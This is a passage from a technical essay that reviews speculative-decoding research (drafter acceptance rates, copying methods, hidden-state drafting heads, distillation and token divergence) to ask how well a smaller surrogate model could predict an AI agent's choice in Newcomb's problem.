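If acceptances were independent, a length of 2.44 would correspond to a rate of about 0.68 per token. The Llama pair would range from 0.59 on roleplay to 0.75 on coding. An agent's prose reasoning about a philosophical puzzle is probably closest to the humanities category, where both pairs would have a rate of about 0.64.

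The two means are almost equal, although the Qwen target is nearly 400 times the size of its drafter and the Llama target about 60 times. This is further evidence that the size ratio matters less than one might expect. But the comparison is loose, because the Qwen target is a mixture of experts, which uses only part of its weights for each token.

For the Llama pair on mathematics, the rate works out to 0.67, well below the 0.76 of Liu and colleagues and further below 0.87. Nearly identical drafting setups can thus give quite different rates, plausibly because the problems differ in difficulty, so an acceptance rate is hard to interpret without knowing the prompts.

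### The same pair on different requests

Liu and colleagues also measured how acceptance varies within a single task. For up to 200 requests from each dataset, they had the drafter propose 20 tokens from every position in the target's text and recorded how many the target would have produced itself. They moved forward one token at a time, whereas ordinary decoding would have skipped past the accepted tokens.

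On InstructCoder, a set of code-editing requests, the average run for Llama 3 70B with its small drafter ranged from 5.6 tokens on some requests to 18.3 on others, out of a possible 21, counting the target's own token. Under the independence assumption, those lengths correspond to per-token acceptance rates of about 0.82 and 0.99. The same drafter can therefore be wrong about one token in six on one code-editing request and one in seventy on another. Liu and colleagues suggest that the drafter follows the target closely on some requests and diverges early on others.

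A predictor making a one-off forecast would therefore have to measure agreement on prompts very similar to the one in question, and there may be few such prompts for a Newcomb-like problem.

How well copying from earlier text works also depends on the position within a request. Liu and colleagues studied Qwen3-8B reasoning at length about graduate-level science questions. Copying generally became more successful as the output went on, because the model kept reusing the same variables, equations and phrases, but it became less successful again towards the end. They attribute this drop to the model having stopped reasoning and begun its final answer, which repeats less. An agent's decision usually appears at that point, so an average over the whole text can overstate how well copying would predict the decision.

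### Copying as a predictor

The copying method needs no trained drafter. In the version Liu and colleagues tested, the software takes the last three to seven tokens, looks for the same sequence earlier in the text and proposes the tokens that followed it. Papers often call this an n-gram method, but it differs from a bigram table, which holds general statistics about a language.

Copying works very well for code editing. In one example, the user supplies a short program describing a car and asks the model to replace the text that stores the car's colour with a fixed list of colours. Most of the answer is the original program, unchanged. Averaged over two Llama targets, copying produced runs of 7.27 tokens on the code-editing dataset InstructCoder, against 1.41 on GSM8K and 2.02 on ShareGPT, a collection of chat conversations. A trained drafting component attached to the target produced runs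 of only about 4.2 tokens on InstructCoder.

To check that repetition was the cause, Liu and colleagues scored each answer from 0 to 1 by its overlap with the prompt, counting shared sequences of up to four tokens. For Llama 3.1 8B, copying beat the trained component at every server load once the score passed about 0.6. Its speedup was then up to 53% higher when it proposed three tokens at a time and up to 100% higher when it proposed five. Below that score, the trained component usually did better. The two methods also succeed at different places in the same text. In a simulation where the software always had advance information on which method would do better and how many tokens would be accepted, speedup reached as much as 4.9 times.

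*An Empirical Study of Speculative Decoding on Software Engineering Tasks*, by Li, Chen and colleagues, extends this to six coding benchmarks and one chat benchmark. It gives detailed results for two copying methods under greedy decoding, but tests no separate small drafter. One of the methods, suffix decoding, also searches earlier outputs and drafts more tokens when it finds a longer match. It averaged 1.09 accepted tokens per check when models wrote new code, 2.75 when they edited code, 3.79 when they repaired it and 0.52 on chat. These averages exclude the token that the target model itself adds at each check.

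Their results for the other method, prompt lookup, are puzzling. With Qwen3-32B writing new code for programming-contest problems, it averaged 2.89 accepted tokens per check, which should mean nearly four tokens from each run of the target, but generation was only 1.13 times as fast. Li and colleagues attribute the small speedup to time spent searching the text. That seems doubtful, because Liu and colleagues found that this kind of search took under 2% of running time, and requests on this benchmark averaged only about 800 tokens in a test with another model, which leaves little text to search. The average would also be high despite the small speedup if it covered only the rounds in which prompt lookup found something to copy. The suffix-decoding figures are probably a better guide to how much of a text one can predict by copying.

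Copying would help little with a choice between two options, because the prompt usually names both. A description of Newcomb's problem contains both "take only the opaque box" and "take both boxes", so a search for matching text could return either.

High agreement can also mean that the target has failed. On SWE-bench, which asks models to fix real faults in software projects, Llama 3.1 8B solved only 1.4% of the tasks. Yet its text had the highest acceptance in the study, averaging 5.48 accepted tokens per check. The model often got stuck repeating the same reasoning and commands. Li and colleagues counted a run as a loop if the model repeated an identical block at least five times, and found loops in 226 of the 500 tasks. Measuring the predictability of AI agents on such logs would give an inflated figure, largely because of these loops.

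Abramovich and colleagues found a related problem with testing servers on random tokens, as engineers sometimes do. Some models treat the tokens as noise and reply with a stock acknowledgement, which a draft model predicts easily. Others respond as if a stray word were the topic, which tends to lower acceptance. In the setup they measured, tests with random tokens overstated the speed of speculative decoding by 23% on average.

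### Is chat easier or harder than mathematics?

Most of these results suggest that open-ended text is harder to predict than code or mathematics. *Acceptance Dynamics Across Cognitive Domains in Speculative Decoding*, by Seifeldin Abdellatif, reports the reverse. Abdellatif used the 1.1-billion-parameter TinyLlama to draft for a compressed Llama 2 7B on 50 prompts from each of four domains. The mean acceptance probability was highest for chat, at 0.565, followed by code at 0.538, word problems at 0.532 and algebra at 0.518.

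Abdellatif's averaging method could have produced this order. The drafter proposed trees of tokens, starting with its top three and adding up to two more after each. Abdellatif calculated min(1, p/q) for every token in the tree and took an unweighted average. Two of the three tokens at the first step, and roughly half of those at later steps, were the drafter's second or third choices. In ordinary speculative decoding, the drafter would rarely propose those tokens when it was confident, so they would hardly affect the acceptance rate.

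A plain average of the scores for the drafter's top three choices can rank an open-ended sentence far above a calculation on which the models almost perfectly agree. Suppose the next token in a calculation is "4", and the target gives it a probability of 0.99 and the drafter 0.98. The drafter gives its second and third choices probabilities of 0.01 and 0.005, and the target gives them 0.001 and 0.0005. The three scores are 1, 0.1 and 0.1, which average 0.4, although the true acceptance probability is about 0.98. In the ferry example, where several words are reasonable, the scores are 0.83, 1 and 1, which average 0.94, and the true acceptance probability is 0.90.

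Two of Abdellatif's other results count against the averaging as the full explanation. If it were, acceptance should tend to be higher where the target's probabilities are more spread out. Within each of the four domains, acceptance was slightly lower there, with rank correlations between −0.15 and −0.20. Algebra also had the lowest acceptance, even though its probabilities were more spread out than those of code or word problems. Abdellatif doesn't give separate figures for the drafter's first choices, which would settle the question.

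Abdellatif's explanation is that chat replies are full of stock phrases that both models have learned, while TinyLlama is too weak at arithmetic to predict a 7B model's algebra. The SPEED-Bench results fit the second point, because how hard mathematics is to predict seems to depend on whether the small model can do it. Mathematics was no easier to predict than creative writing with the Llama pair (2.43 against 2.45), but much easier with the Qwen pair (2.69 against 2.19).

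The first part is harder to assess. Abdellatif stopped every reply at 64 tokens, which would give stock openings more weight than they have in a full answer. Across the four domains together, however, acceptance of the drafter's next-token proposals was slightly higher in the second half of those 64 tokens (0.548) than in the first (0.520).

The two orders differ partly because of how acceptance was measured and partly because of which models were used, and neither holds for language models in general. Roleplay's low rank looks more reliable, because it came last for both separate drafters on SPEED-Bench. A drafter is least useful where many continuations would be equally good and the target's choice among them is nearly arbitrary.

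### Temperature

Acceptance usually falls when the target model samples instead of decoding greedily. For T5-XXL, moving from greedy decoding to temperature 1 lowered the acceptance rate by 11 to 13 points on translation and by 12 to 18 points on summarisation. On SPEED-Bench, the mean acceptance length fell from 2.44 to 1.98 for the Llama pair (a drop in the per-token acceptance rate from about 0.68 to 0.54) and from 2.43 to 2.21 for the Qwen pair. Abramovich and colleagues ran the two pairs on different serving software, so the difference between the two declines may not come from the models.

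Greedy decoding makes acceptance easier because the draft model only has to rank the same token first as the large model. A small model often does this while giving that token a much lower probability than the large model does.

LaMDA's rates hardly changed with the two larger drafters, however, and the GPT-like model's rose by one percentage point. LaMDA always samples from only its 40 most probable tokens, which may remove some of the disagreement. Copying was also barely affected on SPEED-Bench, where its mean length for Llama fell from 1.41 to 1.37.

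### The target does not always agree with itself

Greedy decoding doesn't always produce the same text from the same prompt, even though it involves no random draws. Liu and colleagues sent 500 chat prompts to Llama 3.1 8B at temperature 0, without speculative decoding, and changed only the number of requests the server handled at once. The average reply was 737 tokens long with one request at a time, 708 with 16, 674 with 32, 687 with 64 and 714 with 128. Reply lengths varied similarly with speculative decoding and were sometimes longer and sometimes shorter than the baseline, which suggests that the variation doesn't come from a fault in the method.

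Liu and colleagues attribute the variation to the way chips do arithmetic. A chip splits a long sum into parts that it calculates in parallel, rounding the results as it goes. A different split can change the last digits of the total, which can reverse the order of two tokens with almost equal scores. The model then continues from a different token, and everything after that may differ.

Average lengths don't show how many replies changed or whether any conclusions did. The largest gap, 63 tokens, adds up to about 31,500 tokens over 500 prompts. Liu and colleagues allowed replies of up to 8,192 tokens, so as few as four prompts could account for that total if their replies ran to the limit in one condition and ended almost immediately in the other.

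The variation nevertheless limits what any predictor can achieve. Given the same prefix, two runs of a model should almost always choose the same next token, because rounding changes the choice only when the top candidates are nearly tied. But when each run continues from its own text, one reversed near-tie is enough to make the texts diverge. An exact copy of an agent on a lightly loaded server may therefore write something different from the agent on a busy one. If the agent takes one box under some server loads and two under others, even a predictor with the agent's weights would need to know the load to be sure of the answer.

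## Drafters that read the large model's internal state or train on its outputs

Most of the drafters described so far saw only the target's text. Many newer ones also read the target's internal activations while it runs, and engineers often train them on text that the target wrote. Some of the highest published acceptance rates come from these drafters, so those rates measure how well a predictor can do with access to the target's internal state.

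### How an EAGLE head drafts

A language model passes text through a stack of layers. Each layer represents every token as a long list of numbers, called a hidden state, which the next layer takes as input. After the last layer, the output head turns the final token's hidden state into probabilities for the next token.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *EAGLE*, attached a small drafter to the hidden states that the target feeds to its output head. Suppose the target has just processed "The ferry leaves the" and chosen "harbour" as the next word. Drafting then goes as follows:

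1. The drafter receives the target's hidden states for "The ferry leaves the", along with the chosen word "harbour".
2. From these it estimates the hidden state that the target would have after processing "harbour".
3. The target's own output head turns this estimate into probabilities, and the software picks a word from them, say "at".
4. The drafter adds its estimate and the word "at" to its input, estimates the hidden state after "at", and continues in the same way.

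The target then checks the draft as usual. The check also produces real hidden states for the accepted words, and the next round starts from those.

The drafter needs the chosen word because, under sampling, the hidden state doesn't determine which word the target will choose. After "I", a target might draw "am" or "always", and the text would continue differently in each case. Zhang and colleagues compared drafters with different inputs, using greedy decoding on Vicuna 7B, a chat model. A drafter that used only tokens made generation 1.5 times as fast, one that used only hidden states 1.9 times, and one that used both hidden states and the chosen word 2.8 times.

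The drafter for Vicuna 7B has only 0.24 billion trainable parameters. On a set of chat prompts, Vicuna accepted 79% of the drafter's guesses when all the hidden states the drafter read came from Vicuna itself. The rate was 74% when one of them was the drafter's own estimate and 67% when four were. For a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, whose drafter has just under a billion trainable parameters, the corresponding rates were 75%, 69% and 64%.

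The current version, EAGLE-3, combines hidden states from near the beginning, middle and end of the target model's layers, according to *Exploring Speculative Decoding in vLLM on AMD GPUs*, a guide from the vLLM project. *When Does Better Acceptance Pay?* (2026) reports that EAGLE-3 is trained to match the target's next-token probabilities and no longer to reproduce the target's hidden states.

### How a multi-token prediction head drafts

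A multi-token prediction (MTP) head works in nearly the same way, but the model's developer usually builds it into the model. *AngelSpec* (Liu, Cen and colleagues, 2026) describes the one in Hy3, a family of models from Tencent. The head merges the target's hidden state with the latest token and passes the result through a single layer. The target's output head turns that layer's output into probabilities for the next token. To guess the token after that, the head runs the same layer again on the hidden state it just produced and the token it just guessed.

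Google distributes the MTP head for its Gemma 4 models as a separate file, but the head still has to read the target's internal activity and cache. The cache stores intermediate results for all the text so far, so the head doesn't need to process that text itself.

### Why this resembles reading a half-finished computation

Both kinds of head start after the target model has run the whole prefix through all its layers, and they add about one more layer. The 79% for Vicuna therefore shows that 0.24 billion parameters are enough to extend a computation that the 7-billion-parameter model has mostly done, not that they are enough to predict the larger model on their own.

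The target model computes its hidden state from the prefix and its own weights, so reading that state helps the drafter only by saving it work. In principle, a good enough drafter could do as well from the text alone, and one experiment suggests that the difference can be small.

In *PARD-2*, An, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a drafter that can run with or without the target model's hidden states. With Qwen3-8B as the target, greedy decoding and 16 drafted tokens per round, the drafter averaged 6.98 tokens per check with the hidden states and 6.14 without. If acceptances were independent, these averages would correspond to acceptance rates of about 0.87 and 0.85 per token. The gap between the rates was larger on chat prompts, roughly four percentage points.

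Even these gaps may overstate how much the hidden states help, because the drafter had them in nine out of ten training examples and may have come to rely on them. An and colleagues also trained separate drafters with and without hidden states, using a simpler version of their method and eight drafted tokens per round. The averages were 4.96 with hidden states and 4.70 without, again a difference of one or two points per token.

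### How far ahead the hidden state helps

The head in the original Hy3 did well on its first guess and much worse on the next two. Liu and colleagues at Tencent then trained it further, and tested it before and after with greedy decoding on seven sets of mathematics, coding and chat prompts. They report cumulative rates, the share of rounds in which a guess and all those before it were accepted. The last two columns show these rates converted to ordinary acceptance rates.

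| Guess | Cumulative, before | Cumulative, after | Acceptance rate, before | Acceptance rate, after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | 0.799 | 0.814 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| Second | 0.518 | 0.653 | 0.65 | 0.80 |
| Third | 0.266 | 0.524 | 0.51 | 0.80 |

The original training had the head make one guess at a time, always from a real hidden state and real text. In use, its second and third guesses depended on its own earlier output, which the original training had not included. The further training ran the head for several steps at a time on its own guesses and used replies written by Hy3. Liu and colleagues made both changes together, so their figures don't show how much each contributed.

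The fall from 0.80 to 0.51 was therefore mostly due to flawed training. A head that has learned to use the target model's hidden state at one token can evidently predict the next few tokens well.

The head probably does get somewhat worse at guessing further ahead, even though its acceptance rate stays flat at 0.80. The target tests the third guess only when it has accepted the first two, which happens more often in easy passages, so a head that was equally good at every distance should show a rising rate. The average also covers very different kinds of text. After the further training, the accepted lengths imply a rate of about 0.90 on school arithmetic and 0.65 on AlpacaEval, a set of open-ended chat requests.

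The decline is clearer in longer drafts. The vLLM guide gives cumulative rates for the built-in MTP head of Qwen3.5-27B on the same arithmetic problems. With seven guesses per round, the acceptance rate falls from 0.95 for the first guess to about 0.86 for the seventh when the first six are accepted. All seven are accepted in 43% of rounds.

Training seems to matter here too. DeepSeek's drafter for Qwen3-8B uses another method of reading hidden states, DSpark, and its file name suggests it was trained on blocks of seven tokens. When it drafted 11 tokens at a time, its acceptance rate was still about 0.92 on the seventh but fell to 0.75 by the eleventh.

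Seven tokens is about five words, and none of these measurements reaches past the reasoning that an agent may write before it chooses.

### Inside access does not guarantee a high rate

In *Performance improvements with speculative decoding in vLLM for gpt-oss* (2026), Red Hat tested OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b with an EAGLE-3 drafter from NVIDIA, using prompts from ShareGPT, a collection of chat conversations.

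| Tokens drafted per round | Share of drafted tokens accepted | Tokens per check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 45.4% | 1.91 |
| 3 | 35.6% | 2.07 |
| 4 | 28.3% | 2.13 |

The percentages must be shares of all drafted tokens, because each length equals 1 plus the number of drafted tokens times the percentage. The article instead takes the 45.4% to mean that nearly half of the two-token drafts passed in full. A length of 1.91 with two drafted tokens implies that each token has about a 0.58 chance of passing if those before it passed, so both would pass in only a third of rounds. Drafting a third token added 0.16 tokens per round, which suggests that all three passed about one time in six.

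A rate of 0.58 is lower than several of the text-only drafters' rates in the last section, though those were measured on other prompts and targets. Liu, Yu and colleagues also found in their vLLM study that a separate 1-billion-parameter drafter can beat an EAGLE head on a 70B target.

Two drafters with the same design and the same target can also perform very differently. An and colleagues tested one EAGLE-3 head for Qwen3-8B on the arithmetic problems and got 2.44 tokens per check with eight guesses. The vLLM guide reports 4.25 with seven guesses for a head from another publisher. The test conditions weren't identical, but such a large gap probably comes mostly from how the publishers trained the heads.

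### Training a drafter to imitate its target

The usual method is distillation. The target model generates replies to many prompts, and the software records its next-token probabilities at each position. Training then brings the drafter's probabilities closer to these, usually by reducing the KL divergence.

The vLLM guide recommends training a drafter on replies generated by the exact target model it will serve, with the same settings. Reformatting replies from another source to suit the target is not equivalent. The benefit was small in the one direct comparison by Zhang and colleagues, where an EAGLE drafter for a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model averaged 3.75 tokens per check after training on the target's replies and 3.62 after training on existing conversations. In both cases, however, the drafter also read the target's hidden states, which gave it another source of information about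 the target.

Xia, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Acceptance-Aware Draft Model Training for Speculative Decoding*, point out that minimizing KL divergence and maximizing acceptance lead to the same drafter only if the drafter can match the target perfectly. A small drafter can't, so the best achievable drafter depends on which goal it is trained for.

Suppose, as an invented example, that a drafter can't distinguish two kinds of prompt. The target is certain to write "one" on 60% of the prompts and "both" on the other 40%. The drafter minimizes its KL divergence by always giving "one" a probability of 0.6 and "both" 0.4. Its guesses are then accepted with probability 0.6 on the first kind of prompt and 0.4 on the second, a weighted average of 0.52. If it always proposed "one", 60% of its guesses would be accepted, although its KL divergence would be infinite. Always proposing "one" is better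 for speed and is right more often, but the 0.6 and 0.4 probabilities are more informative about how likely each choice is.

Xia and colleagues train for the expected number of accepted tokens. With three guesses, whose acceptance probabilities are a₁, a₂ and a₃, that number is

a₁ + a₁a₂ + a₁a₂a₃.

A wrong first guess wastes the whole draft, so the first acceptance probability appears in every term and training gives it the most weight. For greedy decoding, the paper uses the probability the drafter gives the target's top token as each acceptance probability. For sampling, it uses the overlap between the drafter's and target's distributions. The paper reports longer accepted runs than with KL training when the measure matches the way the target decodes.

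Acceptance-based methods gave only a slight gain when the AngelSpec team tested them on a small model with four guesses per round. Training on the words of the text alone averaged 3.80 tokens per check, matching the target's probabilities by KL divergence averaged 3.92, and the best acceptance-based method averaged 3.96. Training on total variation distance from the start averaged only 3.03, because that measure gives a weak training signal while the drafter is still far from the target.

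### Predictors sorted by access

A predictor may have only the prompt, or it may also have the target's past outputs, text so far or hidden state. The table shows which combination the predictor had for each measured rate. Several rates were converted from acceptance lengths, and the prompts differ from row to row, so only the two PARD-2 figures are directly comparable.

| What the predictor has | Measured case | Acceptance rate |
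| --- | --- | --- |
| Prompt only | None | None |
| Prompt and past outputs | None | None |
| Text so far | LaMDA drafters of 100M to 8B parameters | 0.61 to 0.75 |
| Text so far, plus training to imitate the target | PARD-2 without hidden states, Qwen3-8B | 0.85 |
| Text so far, such training and the hidden state | PARD-2 with hidden states, Qwen3-8B | 0.87 |
| | Hy3's MTP head after further training | 0.80 |
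| | EAGLE, Vicuna 7B | 0.67 to 0.79 |
| | EAGLE-3, gpt-oss-120b | 0.58 |

Small models that a company releases alongside a large one may belong in this category, because the company may have trained them on the large model's outputs.

The first two rows, which describe the predictor in Newcomb's problem, are empty because every acceptance rate is measured from text that the target model has already accepted.

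They also describe the information that one AI agent could plausibly have about another company's agent. It could have access to the problem that both face and to the other agent's past answers, collected from public transcripts or by paying to use the same model. It might see the messages that the other agent sends during a negotiation, but often not the private reasoning behind them. Without access to the other model's probabilities, it would have to train its surrogate on the text alone. The AngelSpec test suggests that this makes little difference, at least for a drafter that can read hidden states.

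The model's developer can read its hidden states, and so can anyone who downloads the weights of an open model such as gpt-oss. To calculate the right ones, a predictor also needs the agent's full prompt, including any private instructions. A predictor with the weights and the prompt could run the agent, but guessing the decision from the hidden state at the end of the prompt would take less computation. Processing the prompt takes one run of the target model, while simulating the deliberation takes one run for every token. The acceptance rates don't show how well this guessing would work, because they cover only the next few tokens.

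### When the target or the topic changes

Companies update their models often, and a drafter fitted to the old version may not suit the new one. *Efficiently Aligning Draft Models via Parameter- and Data-Efficient Adaptation* (2026) describes this as a common problem after fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a model to a particular use. The paper says engineers then have to retrain the drafter for each new version.

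*FlexSpec* (2026) reports a preliminary experiment in which a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 drafter had an acceptance rate of 0.72 with the base 70B model on general text. With a version of the 70B model fine-tuned for code, the unchanged drafter's rate was 0.18.

Fine-tuning alone probably doesn't explain such a steep fall. Even a bigram table matched 20% of T5-XXL's tokens in translation, and code is usually easier to draft than most text. The topic changed along with the target, and something else, such as the expected format, may have changed too. The experiment is reasonable evidence that an update can badly damage a surrogate, but it doesn't show how much damage is typical.

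In PARD-2, An and colleagues found a much smaller loss when they used a single drafter with three sizes of Qwen3. The drafter, which did not read the large model's hidden states, averaged 6.14 tokens per check with the 8B model, 6.03 with the 14B and 5.75 with the 32B. Models that one company trained in similar ways can evidently be alike enough to share a drafter.

A drafter's accepted length can fall considerably when the topic changes, even if the target model stays the same. *Osprey* (2026) reports tests of EAGLE-3 drafters for Qwen3-8B, each adapted to one of five domains and tested on all five. The drafter adapted to mathematics had an average accepted length of 5.06 on mathematics and 2.39 on the other four domains. Across all five drafters, the average was 3.97 in the drafter's own domain and about 2.98 elsewhere. *Osprey* proposes broader training before the adaptation, which raised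 the mathematics drafter's average on the other four domains to 2.90.

*Not-a-Bandit* (2025) found the same pattern with seven domains and the same target. Each specialised drafter did well on its own domain but worse than a general EAGLE drafter on average across the seven. *Training-free Dropout Sampling for Semantic Token Acceptance in Speculative Decoding* (2026) reports that Llama 3.3 70B had a low acceptance rate for drafts from an EAGLE-3 head on KoMT-Bench, a Korean chat benchmark, because the drafts were unlike the head's training data.

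Text length can have a similar effect. Meng cites researchers who found that acceptance falls over the course of a long text for drafters trained for a particular target. They attributed the fall to training on shorter texts. Meng found no such fall for independent drafters over long chains of reasoning.

A Newcomb-like problem would probably be an unfamiliar topic for a surrogate too. A predictor could prepare by collecting the agent's answers to similar problems. It could also keep learning, as in *When Drafts Evolve* (2026), where the software updates the drafter during use according to which guesses the target accepts. That helps with an agent the predictor meets repeatedly, but the predictor has to make its first prediction without such feedback.

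## Which tokens the small model misses, and what that does to the answer

An acceptance rate counts all mismatches equally, whether the drafter proposed "let us" for "let's" or "both" for "one". What it shows about decisions therefore depends on which tokens the drafter gets wrong. *R2R* (Fu, Ge and colleagues, 2025) sorted about 800,000 mismatches between two models by whether they changed the meaning of the text. It also tested each model on its own, so its figures help assess both same-prefix and free-running agreement for a single pair.

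### Sorting mismatches by meaning

The pair was R1-32B and R1-1.5B, two Qwen models that DeepSeek trained to imitate its much larger reasoning model, R1. Reasoning models write a long chain of thought before they reply. Fu and colleagues used greedy decoding and worked in four steps:

1. R1-32B wrote a full answer to each of about 2,000 questions.
2. R1-1.5B processed that answer and gave its own top choice for the next token at every position.
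3. Wherever the two differed, the software put in the small model's token, and R1-32B continued from there to the end of the sentence.
4. A third model, Qwen2.5-72B, compared the new sentence with the original. If the change affected the meaning, reasoning, logic or conclusion, the token counted as divergent, and otherwise as neutral.

In one calculation, R1-32B wrote "Let's think step by step". After "Let", R1-1.5B predicted "us" instead of "'s", giving "Let us think about it step by step", a neutral change. Later, R1-32B wrote that a square was hard to work out and turned to rewriting it. R1-1.5B's token would have started to state a value for the square, which the judge labeled divergent.

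| Type of question | Tokens | Small model differed | Divergent | Divergent tokens per answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mathematics | 2.9M | 6.8% | 2.8% | about 140 |
| Code | 3.2M | 10.3% | 4.7% | about 220 |
| Question answering | 1.4M | 20.2% | 9.7% | about 190 |
| All | 7.6M | 10.8% | 4.9% | about 180 |

A little under half of the mismatches changed the meaning, and that share was similar for all three types of question. The mismatch rate varied about threefold across the types. In question answering, which is probably closer than mathematics to an agent's reasoning about a philosophical puzzle, the small model made a divergent choice about once every ten tokens.

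The 4.9% probably overstates the share of tokens that would change the final answer, because the judge was told to count a shift of focus or a change of method as a divergence. One example in its instructions is a choice between integration by parts and integration by substitution, which should give the same result. The judge may also have missed some tokens that matter, since a change that looks harmless at the end of a sentence could affect the answer a page later. Fu and colleagues stopped at the end of the sentence because completing the whole answer after every mismatch would have taken too much computation.

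R1-1.5B is also an unusually good surrogate for R1-32B, because both learned from the same teacher. In *What makes Reasoning Models Different?*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested three models with 1.5 billion parameters on text that R1-32B had written. R1-1.5B had a low mismatch rate throughout. The other two were a chat model and a base model, which has had no training in following instructions. Their mismatch rates fell to around 20% early in the answer, then rose to about 30% and stayed there. All three were about the same size, so the difference must come mainly from their training.

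### Where the mismatches fall

Li and colleagues found that mismatches with R1-32B cluster at the start of sentences. The mismatch rate dropped steeply over the first few tokens of a sentence, for example from 40% to 15%, and kept falling until the next sentence began. The words most often involved were "wait", "perhaps", "maybe", "let" and "alternatively".

The mismatches between the small and large models' tokens have been described as mostly stylistic, which probably understates their importance. "Wait" usually introduces a second look at something the model has just written. In Newcomb's problem, an agent that has argued for taking both boxes may write "Wait", reconsider and take only one. If a small model standing in for that agent writes "So" at the same point, it will go straight to its conclusion.

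Results from Li and colleagues' own decoding method suggest the same. The large model writes the opening of a sentence and the small model finishes it. On four sets of mathematics and science problems, this method kept 86% to 100% of the large model's performance.

*Reasoning Can Be Restored by Correcting a Few Decision Tokens* (Shen, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) studied text that the small model wrote itself. Qwen3-0.6B-Base worked through mathematics problems, and the reasoning model Qwen3-8B calculated its own probabilities at every position. A very small share of the tokens accounted for most of the disagreement. The sharpest disagreements were most common about 5% of the way through an answer, and after the first 20% they were not much more common than if they had been spread evenly. Planning words made up 14% of these sharpest disagreements, compared with 2% of all the tokens that a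 simple classifier could label as planning or execution.

Early in an answer, a model chooses an approach, and a small model may choose differently from a large one even if it can carry out either approach well. An agent thinking about Newcomb's problem makes a similar choice when it decides whether to ask first what its act would cause or what its act would indicate.

### The small model is usually less sure where it goes wrong

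Entropy measures how spread out a model's next-token probabilities are, and is zero when one token has all the probability. Fu and colleagues found that R1-1.5B's average entropy was 3.8 times as high at divergent tokens as at the others. Divergent tokens were also more common among rare words.

A surrogate's errors can therefore be predicted to some extent without running the target. Shen and colleagues tested this kind of prediction on whole answers. On school arithmetic, they scored each of the small model's answers by its 100 largest disagreements with the 8B model. A wrong answer scored higher than a right one 85% of the time, compared with 82% for a score based only on the small model's own entropy. On harder problems, the figures were 77% and 72%. These scores predict whether the small model is wrong, which is only roughly the same as whether it differs from the large one.

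The warning produces many false alarms. Fu and colleagues trained a small network, the router, to flag divergent tokens from R1-1.5B's probabilities and internal state, and used R1-32B for each token it flagged. On recent competition problems, the router flagged 12.4% of tokens, although only 2.8% of mathematics tokens are labelled divergent. The comparison is rough because they set the router's threshold to meet a computing budget, but most of the alarms were probably unnecessary.

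*When Does Better Acceptance Pay?*, a controlled study from October 2026, compares drafters that read the target's hidden states, with Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B as targets. In all three types of drafter examined, the target tended to be more uncertain, as measured by entropy, at the rejected position than at the accepted tokens before it.

Some of this pattern would appear even if the drafter were an exact copy of the target. In these tests, the target sampled at temperature 1, while the drafter always proposed its top token. Under the sampling rule, such a proposal is accepted with the probability the target assigns to that token. If the target's top token has a probability of 0.5, the copy's proposal would be rejected half the time.

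The study's greedy decoding results avoid this problem, because an exact copy of the target would always match. The study divides ten benchmarks into a low-entropy half and a high-entropy half. For Qwen3-8B with a DSpark drafter and a budget of 16 tokens per check, the average number of tokens per check was 8.04 on the low-entropy half and 4.79 on the high-entropy half. With sampling, the averages were 6.34 and 3.55, a similar proportional drop. Drafters therefore rank the target's top token first less often on tasks where the target is less certain. The kind of task is a poor guide to this uncertainty, since two coding benchmarks, LiveCodeBench and SWE-Bench, had the lowest and highest entropy of the ten.

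The link between entropy and the tokens the small model misses fits Sharma's calculation that only a very close surrogate is guaranteed to predict the choice of an agent torn between taking one box and taking two in Newcomb's problem.

### Correcting only the tokens that matter

If the divergent tokens explain the performance gap between the two models, replacing only those tokens should make the small model perform like the large one. Fu and colleagues tested this on 17 problems from the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics competition, all of which R1-32B had solved within 8,000 tokens. The small model wrote the text, and the large model supplied a token only where the sorting procedure found a divergence. Together, the two models solved 16 of the 17 problems.

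The paper says that the mixture relied on R1-1.5B for "only 3%" of the tokens, which almost certainly swaps the two models by mistake. The large model generates only the divergent tokens, which make up 2.8% of the mathematics text in the paper's table, so R1-1.5B must have generated about 97%.

The sorting procedure is too slow for practical use because it runs the large model and the judge at every mismatch. With the router in its place, the mixture solved 55% of the problems from the 2024 and 2025 competitions, compared with 57% for R1-32B alone and 12% for R1-1.5B alone. Fu and colleagues also trained another router to catch every mismatch, including the neutral ones. With that router, the large model supplied slightly more of the text, 14.4%, but accuracy fell to 40%, presumably because many of the tokens it replaced were harmless.

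Shen and colleagues got a similar result with their Qwen3 pair. The 0.6B model alone averaged 13.0% accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks. Accuracy rose to 29.1% when the 8B model replaced about 4% of the tokens, one at a time, where the two models disagreed most sharply. Replacing 25% of tokens raised it only to 26.4% when the positions were random and 25.7% when they were at the start of the answer. With 13% of tokens replaced at the sharpest disagreements, accuracy reached 52.4%, still well below the 8B model's 78.1%.

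One of their examples is a word problem about goals in a football match. On its own, the 0.6B model misread a clause about the second half, answered 42, then 13.5, and repeated itself indefinitely. With help, its text included a few inserted words, such as "Wait" and "Let me double-check". The model then did most of the remaining arithmetic itself and reached the right answer, 16.

These experiments show that a small model can often carry out a line of reasoning it would not have chosen, but not that it can predict which line the large model will choose, because the large model supplied those choices. Shen and colleagues report that the small model's entropy alone is a fairly good guide to where it needs help, so a predictor with limited access to the agent's model could use that access where its surrogate is least certain. A predictor with no access has to rely on its surrogate even at those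 points.

### From tokens to final answers

Fu and colleagues say that R1-1.5B and R1-32B give different final answers on 45% of AIME questions, but the true share is probably higher. The two models' accuracies are 57% and 12%, so Fu and colleagues may have got 45% by subtracting them. That difference is only a minimum, because it leaves out questions that the models answered differently but both got wrong.

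Agreement might be as low as around 12%, assuming that R1-32B solved every problem R1-1.5B solved and that the two never gave the same wrong answer. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so wrong answers seldom match by chance. R1-1.5B may also have often given no answer. Its average output was 28,200 tokens under a limit of about 32,000, and the spread around that average implies that most of its attempts reached or came close to the limit.

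The two models therefore agreed on about 93% of tokens in mathematics when given the same prefix, but on somewhere between roughly 12% and 55% of final answers when each worked alone. AIME problems are very hard for a model this small, so the two would presumably agree more often on easier questions.

One problem asked for the largest possible real part of an expression containing a complex number z. Both models began in nearly the same words and wrote z in the same polar form, but R1-32B arrived at 540 and R1-1.5B at 300 + 12√13, or about 343.

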